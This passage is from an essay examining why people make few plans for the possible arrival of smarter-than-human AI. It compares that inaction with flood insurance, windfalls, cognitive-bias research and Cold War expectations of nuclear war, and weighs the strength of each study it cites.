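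People can also make the opposite mistake and divide a risk into pieces so small that they ignore it. A 1% yearly chance is about 0.003% a day. *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) uses this to explain why motorists in the 1970s were reluctant to wear seat belts. Drivers considered one trip at a time, and the chance of dying on any single trip was too low to worry them.

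Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether showing people a risk over many plays, rather than one, changes whether they buy insurance. In six online experiments, they gave people $95, or the equivalent in an invented currency, and offered insurance against a 1% chance of a large loss. In the first experiment, people chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Some saw the 1% figure, while others saw the 26% chance of at least one loss in thirty plays. One participant in a hundred, chosen at random, played for real money.

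The 26% figure raised the share who took the certain loss by 12 percentage points. When the researchers presented the same choice as insuring a house against floods, the thirty-year figure raised purchases by 15 points, from 62%. In most of the experiments the effect lasted through fifteen rounds, even though people learned after each round whether a flood had come.

The gain was smallest, at 6 points, among people who lived in flood-prone American counties. Their behaviour matters most, since many of them had seen real floods. More of them (72%) bought insurance even without the thirty-year figure, so fewer were left to persuade. A flood in the game also eliminated the effect in the following round.

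Stretching the period did not always help either. Showing the risk over 5 years worked about as well as showing it over 10, 30 or 200. In the last experiment, which varied the probability and the period separately, an extra percentage point of risk increased purchases half as much over 200 years as over 10. People apparently noticed that the same total risk spread over two centuries is smaller each year. They also seemed to misread the period as a deadline. Some who saw the five-year risk dropped their insurance just after round five, as though they were now safe. People who hear that AGI will probably come by 2030 could make the same mistake in 2031 if it has not arrived.

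A 25-year-old worker might think the transition has a 2% chance of coming each year. By that estimate, it almost certainly won't come this year, but it is more likely than not to come before she retires at 65. If each year she considers only the year ahead, she can reach retirement without ever having thought about the chance over her whole career.

### Tickets and inheritances

Hardly anyone who buys a lottery ticket plans for winning, and the odds make that reasonable. The chance of winning the jackpot in the largest American draws is roughly one in 300 million. Even if a buyer's time is worth only $20 an hour, an hour of planning would have to improve the result of winning by $6 billion to break even, which is more than the prize.

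People do plan for good fortune when they know who it will come from, and they can often see an inheritance coming. 24/7 Wall St.'s *61% of Americans Have No Will* (2026) reports a survey for the insurer Northwestern Mutual in which 69% of the Millennials who expected an inheritance called it critical or highly critical to their long-term financial security. These people are planning around a windfall, perhaps too much, since their parents may need the money for a care home or may never have signed a will.

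People who come into money behave less dramatically than the newspaper stories suggest. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) surveyed lottery players in Massachusetts, where winners received their prizes in yearly instalments. For each extra dollar of prize money a year, winners earned about 11 cents less from work. They also saved about 16% of what they had received. Most of them evidently didn't need to plan in advance to avoid quitting work or spending all the money.

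A windfall doesn't necessarily fix bad finances, though. Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba (2011) compared people who had won $50,000 to $150,000 in the Florida lottery with people who had won small prizes. The larger prizes postponed bankruptcies but didn't prevent them.

Some heirs appear to plan before they inherit. Jeffrey Brown, Courtney Coile and Scott Weisbenner (2010) found that an inheritance made older Americans more likely to retire, especially when they hadn't expected it. One reason for the difference may be that people who had expected the money had already arranged their retirement around it.

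### Why an unplanned gain usually costs less

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 both this year and next year, when she will also either gain or lose $40,000. Assume, as economists often do, that each doubling of her spending improves her life by the same amount, and ignore interest.

| Next year's event | Spending with no plan | Spending with a plan | Value of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains $40,000 | $50,000, then $90,000 | $70,000 in each year | Like spending 4% more in both years |
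| Loses $40,000 | $50,000, then $10,000 | $30,000 in each year | Like spending 34% more in both years |

Planning for the loss is worth about eight times as much as planning for the gain, even though the sums are the same size. A woman who doesn't plan for the gain has an ordinary year when she could have had a better one, followed by a very good year, but if she doesn't plan for the loss, she has to live on $10,000.

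People can do most of their planning for a gain after it arrives. A lottery winner can find an adviser the following week, but nobody can insure a house against a flood that has already happened. Planning for a gain can also be risky, because someone who borrows against an expected inheritance is left in debt if it never comes.

Probably the best excuse for ignoring a happy transition is that if machines make everyone rich, people who never prepared will be rich as well. They will have lost only what they gave up unnecessarily beforehand, such as years spent in a job they hated to earn a pension they turned out not to need. Some of those losses are serious, because nobody can get back the time they missed with their children when they were small. A windfall also doesn't help people who die before it comes, or those who have no claim on it because all the gains go to the machines' owners.

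### Why nobody sells a policy against it

Insurance works well for house fires because insurers know roughly how often fires happen, have the money to pay claims, and never see all their customers' houses burn in the same week. They would have none of these advantages in a transition to smarter-than-human machines.

Even flood insurers struggle to estimate how often floods will happen. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found that 69% of the uninsured expected flood damage lay outside the zones that the government maps as high-risk. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Surface Tension*, households and lenders still tend to treat floods as a concern mainly for homes near coasts and rivers. But flood modellers can at least use rainfall records and old high-water marks, while nobody has a record of past transitions to smarter-than-human machines.

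Not knowing the yearly chance of the transition also changes the total risk over a long period. Suppose the yearly chance is either 4% or zero, and each is equally likely. The chance for the first year is 2%, as in the earlier example. Over forty years, however, the total is 40%, not 55%, because there is a 50% chance that there was never any danger, and each quiet year makes this more likely. A small yearly risk still adds up to a large one over decades, but people who compound a guess as if it were a measured flood rate will overstate the total.

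Insurance also depends on the insurer's survival. The federal flood programme has had to borrow about $38.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. It kept paying claims because the government stood behind it. People care a great deal about this kind of backing. Surveys described in *Probabilistic Insurance* found that people wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% risk that the policy wouldn't pay, though under standard theory they should want little more than 1% off. Every private plan for the transition could also fail. If people dislike a 1% chance of failure that much, it isn't surprising that few will spend evenings and savings on retraining that could be useless by the time they finish it.

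The third difficulty is that the losses could all come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are unrelated, about 100 houses burn in a typical year, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. The insurer can charge a little over 1% of a house's value and stay in business. If instead a single event with a 1% yearly chance would destroy all 10,000 houses, the average loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes for every house at once, with enough premiums collected to replace only a few hundred or a few thousand. Insurers deal with hurricanes by passing some of the risk to companies in other countries. That wouldn't work for an event that hit every country at once, and money might not be worth much afterwards.

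### A calamity and a windfall at once

A flood destroys things, so there is less to share afterward. The arrival of smarter-than-human machines might make more of nearly everything while taking away most people's wages. An accountant could lose her salary in the same year that a machine finds a cure for her father's illness, and the company that replaced her would be richer than before.

In one way, smarter-than-human machines are a better prospect for insurance than a flood. If the gains are larger than the losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. No insurance company can arrange this, because it has no claim on the winners' money, but a government could tax them and pay everyone an income. This collective plan would be much easier to agree on before anyone knew who the winners were, because afterward they would have a reason to vote against it and the money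 to campaign against it.

A household that expects both losses and gains from smarter-than-human machines has reason to hesitate. Insuring against the losses means giving something up now, but planning for the gains means enjoying more now, so the household could reasonably do neither.

### What the comparison excuses

We don't need a special theory about machines to explain why most people have no plan for superintelligence, because people often fail to prepare for more familiar events too. Many pass up flood insurance that costs less than the damage they can expect, and most people in their sixties have no will.

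The fact that many people go uninsured is a weaker excuse for ignoring the transition than it sounds, because the uninsured are in very different positions. A man whose house stands on a hill is right to skip flood insurance. The owners of the 2.2 million houses where cover is a bargain are mostly wrong to skip it, unless they can't afford it or are sure that someone else will pay. Ignoring the transition is like skipping insurance on the hill only if the transition is very unlikely or nothing a household could do would help, and we can't tell whether either is true from the number of people who are uninsured.

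People with no plan for the transition have a better excuse, in one respect, than uninsured homeowners on a flood plain. The homeowners have usually turned down a policy that would probably pay out, whereas insurance against the transition doesn't exist. That excuse doesn't apply to disability insurance or a will, which people can get now and which would be useful whatever machines do.

Insurance is also only part of how people deal with floods. It pays for repairs but doesn't hold back the water, so towns build levees and restrict building on low ground. The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal programme sells its policies only in towns that adopt such restrictions. Laws and safety tests meant to prevent an AI catastrophe are more like levees than insurance, and prevention matters more when many people are uninsured.

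## Do habits of thought explain the inaction?

Psychologists have described several habits of thought that would make someone too relaxed about a danger that is large, new and some years away. For example, people may be reassured because their neighbours look calm, or because they can't remember such a thing happening before. Nobody gives these as reasons for having no plan for superintelligence, but psychologists think such influences can sway people without their noticing. If these habits are the real cause, people may have thought of their stated reasons afterwards.

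Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Aaronson about how far off AI was, applied this research to this question in two texts. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) covers the known errors of judgement and how each might distort people's views of threats to humanity. His 2017 essay is about why people wait for a signal before they act. Most of his psychological evidence came from experiments that had nothing to do with AI, and some of these have replicated poorly.

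### What comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit in *Availability*. In their best-known test, most people guessed that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. In fact, more have R as their third letter, but words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park". Researchers repeated the study in 2016 with about 2,900 people and got the same result, according to the *Availability* entry in FORRT's database of replications.

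Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. He quoted a 1962 remark that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience", since they prepare for nothing worse than the worst flood they have seen recently. A worker who has experienced new technology only as a few irritating software upgrades might likewise assume that AI could do nothing worse to her.

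He relied on a 1978 study to show that availability affects how people judge dangers. Americans in that study seemed to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as homicide, and underestimate deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes. Newspaper coverage was skewed in the same direction. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the study together with German and Swiss repeats. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were reliably skewed only in the original study. People seemed to base their estimates on deaths among people they knew rather than on the news. All three samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), but the original is no stronger as evidence than the repeats.

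Another experiment tested whether ease of recall affects people's sense of their own risk. As *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes, Rothman and Schwarz asked people to list either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Among those with no family history of the disease, people who had to list eight felt less at risk than those who had to list three, presumably because the last few were hard to think of. However, according to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), effects of this type often fail to replicate.

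The letter study is solid, but there is much less support for applying its result to dangers. It isn't even clear that availability should make people calm about AI. Yudkowsky himself complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and people with those films in mind should be too frightened. But if people judge risks by what has happened to their friends and relatives, as Pachur's results suggest, they will start to worry about AI when a relative loses a job to it, and they will have no similar experience of superintelligence to make them worry about that.

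### Other people's problem

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that college students tended to rate their own chances of various misfortunes as lower than their classmates'. He called this unrealistic optimism. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, writes that the pattern covers many kinds of misfortune and persists even when people learn the true averages. Ford cites no exact repeat of Weinstein's experiment, but dozens of studies have confirmed a related pattern, the third-person effect, in which people think that harmful or persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

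In polls about AI, people expect larger effects on others than on themselves, which looks like the same thing. Ford measured this gap in a Pew survey of some 5,100 American workers, conducted December 12–18, 2022, about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. In the survey, 71% expected AI to have a major effect on workers generally over the next twenty years, and 40% expected a major effect on themselves.

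Ford then compared workers who used AI at least several times a day with everyone else. If people look for reassurance, heavy users should have a wider gap, because they have seen the technology fail and can tell themselves that it couldn't do their job. If optimism is a fixed trait, using AI should make no difference. If people discount the effect on themselves because they can't picture it, using AI should narrow the gap, which is what Ford found. Among workers who expected a major effect on workers generally, 59% of heavy users also expected one on themselves, against 49% of the others. Among workers who didn't expect a major general effect, the figure was about 9% in both groups.

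Nobody assigned these workers to use AI, so the study can't show that using it changed their minds. A translator who already expected AI to threaten her job might have started using it for that reason, and heavy users may have jobs that are more exposed to AI. Ford acknowledges both possibilities. The survey question was also about a "major" effect, which could be a good one. 35% of the workers counted as heavy users when chatbots were still new to most people, so many of them were probably thinking of things like voice assistants.

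The gap is not necessarily a bias either, since most workers can be right to expect to keep their jobs even when layoffs are coming. Ford points out that nobody knows the workers' true risks, so nobody can say how large the gap should be. Part of it looks sensible, because people who will soon retire have less reason to expect a major effect on themselves. With other factors held equal, workers over 65 were about 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect one.

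### Does a nearer date frighten people more?

According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or that are distant in time, in space or socially. The theory grew out of experiments on near and distant decisions that Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published in 1998. Someone who thinks this way might picture AGI in 2050 as "the end of work" and AGI next year as a mortgage she couldn't pay, and only the second thought is likely to make her plan her finances.

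Construal level theory has done very badly in replications. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026) reports a test by many laboratories, with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, and calls the outcome a "critical challenge" to the theory. Distance in time changed how abstractly people thought by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect of distance in space was also close to zero. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated twenty published studies with larger samples, and nineteen failed to replicate.

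A nearer date could still frighten people more for a simpler reason. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024, in a study described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten a wide range of jobs, including software engineering, teaching and nursing. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group saw no forecast.

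Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any forecast raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change the policies people wanted.

Oddly, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that people may have found that date more credible, though the experiment didn't test credibility. The result may also be chance, since one group can pass a statistical threshold that the others narrowly miss. But if the researchers are right, people who read "2026" didn't believe the forecast, rather than failing to feel how close it was. Their disbelief looks justified,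 since less than a month of 2026 is left and no machine can do a nurse's job.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that telling people how soon the transition might come would be enough to make them prepare. It is weaker evidence about people who come to believe in a near date over months, from several sources they trust, because one short text rarely produces that kind of belief.

### Numbers too large to feel

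In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, three groups of people said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and answer according to how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on the amount.

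Other studies that Yudkowsky cites found similar results with different subjects. In one, people in the American West offered just 28% more to save 57 wilderness areas across four states than to save a single one. When researchers made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600 times larger, people offered four times as much to remove it. People do respond to scale, but far too weakly. These studies did not strictly repeat the bird study, but the pattern is probably not a quirk of one questionnaire, since it appears across different subjects.

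Scope neglect, the failure to feel the difference between a million deaths and eight billion, could explain why people don't campaign harder against a danger that threatens billions. It explains much less about why they don't make private plans, because a family caught in a catastrophe loses everything however many others die, and parents who can't grasp the scale of a disaster still care about their own families.

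*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how people weigh AI catastrophe against smaller harms. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

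People thought present harms were clearly more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings look like scope neglect, since human extinction would be vastly worse than biased hiring software. They may also reflect the rating scale, which stopped at 10, so anyone who gave job losses an 8 could rate extinction at most two points higher.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential threats from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. It didn't do so consistently, though it did make people rate AI as more capable of causing such threats, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, points out that such warnings might still divert funding or regulators' attention. After reading them, people mostly think that catastrophe is possible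 but not very likely soon, which gives them an ordinary reason not to reorganise their lives.

### A room full of smoke

A person may find the warnings convincing but see everyone else in the office working as usual. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) reports the classic experiment on this situation. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. According to Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

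If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and ignored one another, at least one would respond 98% of the time. But at least one student responded in only three groups in eight (38%). Apparently each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so each saw two people who looked calm.

Stalder (2008) writes that a 1981 review of more than fifty studies confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, and that the conclusion hadn't changed since. But Loku, a blog, describes a 2019 study of CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which bystanders usually did step in. A street fight is easy to recognize, though, while a forecast of superintelligence is ambiguous, more like the smoke.

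Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he couldn't remember one in his own life that had turned out to be a real fire. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI, because people could always explain away each new achievement. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

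His prediction has held up so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is near.

Taking cues from calm people is sensible if they know something, but Yudkowsky doubts that they do. At a conference where a panel of leading AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from any worked-out model of progress. His question was a good one, but this is a single anecdote, told by the man who asked it.

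Embarrassment can't explain everything. Raising AI at a union meeting takes some nerve, but people can change their pension contributions without anyone at work seeing. If fear of looking foolish were the main obstacle, people who expect smarter-than-human machines would be making private plans while keeping silent in public. A LessWrong reader also objected that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. An office worker who decides in advance which sign will make her retrain is preparing in much the same way.

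### What workers do with bad news

An experiment on workers shows that people aren't indifferent to every threat. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. On average, they saw a 35% chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years. About half of them then saw a risk figure for their own occupation and how it compared with their guess. The figure was the average guess of similar workers in a 2020 survey, not an expert measurement, but it was an unpleasant surprise to some people.

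Workers who got bad news became no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation, but more likely to say they would join or stay in a union. When the figure was at least 50 percentage points above a worker's own guess, the stated chance of joining or staying in a union rose by 9.3 points. These workers also wanted higher income taxes, by 4 points on average, and a larger basic income.

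Golin and Rauh looked at twenty outcomes, so one or two could have changed by chance. Their combined measure of employment responses, which includes joining a union, didn't change significantly. Still, the pattern makes sense. A cashier who learns that her job is at risk still doesn't know which jobs are safe, so retraining is risky, whereas a union might protect the job she has. Someone who was numb to the danger would have ignored the figure.

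People also often don't do what they say they will. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% did, although it took only a few clicks. If people acted on intentions to join a union at the same rate, the 9.3 points would fall to less than one.

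Some participants had first read a fictitious politician's statement about AI. The statements changed the policies people wanted, but the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 percentage points less willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why politicians avoid the subject. In May 2026, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI was still not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important. If politicians stay quiet because voters don't respond, and voters take their cue from politicians, each group may be treating the other's calm as a sign that there is little to worry about.

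### The same behaviour without a mistake

A sensible person could behave the same way after hearing for years that astonishing machines are coming. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared, a reader on MetaFilter (*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2017) replied that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. After enough false alarms, it is reasonable to pay less attention to the next one. People do leave the building for fire alarms that are nearly always false, but that takes only ten minutes, while leaving a career is a much greater sacrifice.

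She may also distrust the forecasters, since company leaders raise money by promising powerful AI and campaigners raise it by warning of disaster. Discounting both is usually sensible, but it would have misled her lately, because company leaders' recent forecasts were only a little too optimistic while the general public's were much too cautious. And she may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that nothing she could do would make much difference. Doing nothing would then follow logically from her beliefs.

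Yudkowsky warned that someone who learns about biases and looks for them only in opponents becomes worse at changing their own mind. His list includes errors that would make people worry too much as well as too little. In the early 1980s, for example, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The first event can't be more likely, since it is one way for the second to happen. The added detail made it seem more likely, and a detailed story about how AI takes over could seem too plausible for the same reason.

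Researchers could separate the two readings with experiments that mostly haven't been done. Menon and Zhang changed the date of the forecast. Another experiment could keep the date fixed and change the forecaster, from a company that sells AI to a scientist with nothing to gain, and also show participants each forecaster's track record. If people became more worried only when the forecaster was disinterested and had a good record, their earlier calm would look like judgement. Golin and Rauh ran a slightly similar test, telling some workers that the figure came from Oxford economists and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The source made little difference, but neither group was selling anything.

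To test whether a feeling of powerlessness keeps people from acting, researchers could offer workers something cheap that is known to help, such as a free course with a guaranteed job interview. Those who held back because nothing seemed to work should sign up, while those who thought AI would replace only other people should decline. To test whether calm bystanders influence people, researchers could let some choose in private and others in front of colleagues. If embarrassment is the obstacle, more people should sign up in private, but privacy should make little difference if they take their colleagues' calm as a sign that there is no need to act. Giving AI tools to randomly chosen people would show whether using them narrows the gap between the risk people see for others and the risk they see for themselves.

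Optimism is the easiest to check, though not until 2032. Golin and Rauh asked workers to estimate their own chances of losing a job to automation by that year. If researchers find the same workers again then, they can count how many of those who said 5% lost a job to automation.

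## Did people who expected nuclear war change how they lived?

During the Cold War, pollsters often asked Americans whether they expected another world war. About half usually expected one within ten years, and most also thought it would be nuclear. This is the best-documented case of a public that thought an upheaval was likely. Very few of these people built a shelter or joined a campaign. They may have saved slightly less, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

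### How many people expected a war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans in Gallup polls put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989, 29% did (Russett and Slemrod, 1992, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*). *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects about 200 earlier poll results, going back to 1944. Outside the Korean War, an average of 51% of college-educated Americans and 57% of other Americans expected a world war within ten years.

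Expectations of war jumped with the news. One poll was under way in November 1950, when Chinese troops entered the Korean War. Of the people interviewed between November 24 and 27, 73% expected a world war within ten years and 37% within two. Among those interviewed over the next five days, the shares rose to 82% and 58%. Such peaks soon passed, and Mueller found that people's answers depended more on the previous few months than on the previous year.

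The answers also depended on the wording, as they do in polls about AI. When the Roper Poll in the mid-1940s let people answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" a war, fewer people expected war within 25 or 30 years than had expected it within ten in answer to the usual question. Mueller concluded that the polls can show whether fear was rising or falling, but not how many people really believed that war was near.

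Still, people gave high odds when asked for a probability. In the early 1980s, respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and respondents to a Chicago survey put it at one in two. The psychologist Susan Fiske reports both figures in a review of more than fifty studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). By then about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s.

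### Shelters and stored food

Fallout shelters were easiest to sell in the second half of 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin and President Kennedy urged families to prepare. Civil defence officials gave out 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters, according to American Heritage, and the government made shelter builders eligible for insured loans. *The Struggle to Sell Survival*, a history of the trade, describes a former head of the federal civil defence office who had gone into the business and claimed to be selling 200 shelters a week.

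The shelter boom was short. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* puts the total number of shelters after the debates of 1961 and 1962 at only about 200,000, or one for every 110 booklets. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* cites a study that found shelters in 1.4% of households in 1962. That would be more than 700,000, so the two sources probably count different things, but by either figure fewer than one household in fifty had a shelter.

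Many more families took cheaper steps. A Gallup poll described in TIME's *Civil Defense* found that 12 million families, about one in five, had done something to prepare for an atomic attack. Nine million had stored food, which costs little and is also useful in a blizzard, and three million had altered their homes, some by reinforcing a basement.

Families who didn't build shelters had sensible reasons. In March 1962 the journalist Hanson Baldwin argued in The Saturday Evening Post that survivors might leave their shelters to find the land uninhabitable for years, and might absorb a fatal dose of radiation while walking to safety. He quoted a director at Consumer Reports who thought the shelters on offer were costly and unreliable. People in flats had nowhere to put one. Within about half a year the government had largely given up on family shelters and was marking and stocking shelter space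 in existing buildings instead.

Given these doubts, the low number of shelters is poor evidence that people didn't believe their own answers to the pollsters.

### A danger people seldom thought about

Americans did little to prepare for nuclear war and seldom worried about it. Fiske found that the typical adult reported fear when an interviewer raised the subject, but rarely thought about it otherwise. She wrote that "most people do nothing" about the danger. Most didn't write to Congress, sign petitions or give money, although 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides.

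She compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying of it. The friend believed she couldn't change her odds, rarely worried and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was denying reality. The friend's behaviour fitted both descriptions, so nobody could tell from it which was right.

People who thought more about the danger reached very different conclusions. Fiske describes a survey that found "hedonists", who thought the prospect of war justified enjoying themselves now, and "altruistic fatalists", who thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and meant to do good in the meantime. Hedonists would presumably save less, while altruistic fatalists might not change anything that an economist could measure.

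### Did fear of war reduce saving?

The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that many Americans who built no shelters were still reacting to the threat of nuclear war by saving less. Someone who may not live to spend her savings, or to leave them to her children, has less reason to save. He tested this idea in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), using American data from 1948 to 1979.

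No pollster had asked the same question about war throughout those years, so he used the Doomsday Clock. The editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists move its hands closer to midnight when they think the danger of nuclear war has grown. In his data, the clock ranged from two minutes to midnight in the late 1950s to twelve in the mid-1960s. He compared these settings with the share of income that households and companies saved. After adjusting for income, wealth and unemployment, he found that the saving rate was 1.7 percentage points lower at the most dangerous setting than at the safest, a large difference given that the average rate was 10.2%.

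But the clock changed only eight times in those 32 years, so Slemrod was in effect comparing a handful of periods, and anything else that differed between them could have affected saving. The clock was also set by editors, whose fears didn't always match the public's. Mueller found that expectations of war were unusually high during the Korean War and fell after it, but the clock stood closer to midnight in the late 1950s than it had during that war. It also didn't move in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

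The 1970s didn't fit the theory well either, because the clock showed less danger than in the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod argued that a war would have killed more people by then, so he made a second measure that combined the clock with the size of the Soviet arsenal. The two measures give very different estimates for 1979 to 1981, when the clock moved from nine minutes to four. By the clock alone, the saving rate should have fallen by 0.8 points as a result, but by the second measure it should have fallen by 3.9. Slemrod wrote that his evidence wasn't decisive. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he got similar results with an index of press coverage of nuclear war, and again declined to call them conclusive.

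The economists Hendershott and Peek provided a more independent test. They thought that the official statistics mismeasured saving, partly because these counted a new car as consumption and pension contributions as taxes. With the official figures, fear of war had a strong link with lower saving. With their corrected figures, the estimate shrank by nearly three-quarters and was only borderline by the usual statistical test. (The chief statistician of the agency that produces the official figures doubted some of the corrections, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily the right one.)

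#### Comparing countries

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared saving rates with Gallup polls from 1981 to 1984 in twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the United States, 54.5% of people with an opinion saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, the highest share in any of the countries, and the net private saving rate was 9.6%. In Japan, the share was 38% and the saving rate was 19.3%. After adjusting for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked, Slemrod found that the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people expecting war was 10 points higher.

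That figure varies with the method.

| Method | Change in the saving rate when 10 points more of the population expect war |
| --- | --- |
| No adjustment for other factors | −2.5 points |
| Adjusted, with larger countries counting for more | −4.1 points |
| The same, without the United States | −4.3 points |
| Adjusted, with every country counting equally | −2.2 points, but zero is also plausible |

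Twenty countries are very few for a calculation that also adjusts for five other influences. Countries differ in many other ways that affect saving, such as how easily people can borrow. Slemrod also mentions earlier work by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey, who found no consistent link between fear and total saving in several advanced countries.

The estimate also seems too large. The share of Americans who thought a world war was at least as likely as not fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989. If the 4.1-point estimate also applied to changes over time, the saving rate should have risen by more than nine points. Instead, it was lower in 1989 than in 1983, and lower still by the end of the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Rising stock prices and easier credit may have hidden some effect of fear, but probably not one that large.

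#### Asking the savers

Surveys of individuals provide more data points than twenty countries or a few clock settings. According to a grant summary on Grantome, nobody had designed one to test this idea until 1990. Russett and Slemrod then used telephone surveys from April and October of that year. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. They also planned to save less relative to their current saving.

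This is the best evidence, because it links each person's fear to that person's own saving, but it is still a correlation. Mueller noted that people who expect a war also tend to be gloomy about the economy, and gloomy people may save differently for other reasons. Russett and Slemrod adjusted for psychological, demographic and economic characteristics, which helps, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The Boston Fed's finding about workers who fear AI has the same weakness.

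*Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett, 1994) later used a new series of public opinion polls alongside the clock. It found that expecting war reduced saving "in much of" the period from 1948 to 1993, which suggests it had no such effect in the rest. There seems to have been little direct follow-up since. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 suitable studies published since the Cold War, but describes a field that has only partly moved beyond scattered, one-off work.

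A small effect on saving is fairly believable, since the Doomsday Clock study, the comparison of countries and the telephone surveys all found effects in the same direction. But Slemrod or Russett worked on most of these studies, and the estimates differ too much to say how large the effect was.

### Why so few people campaigned

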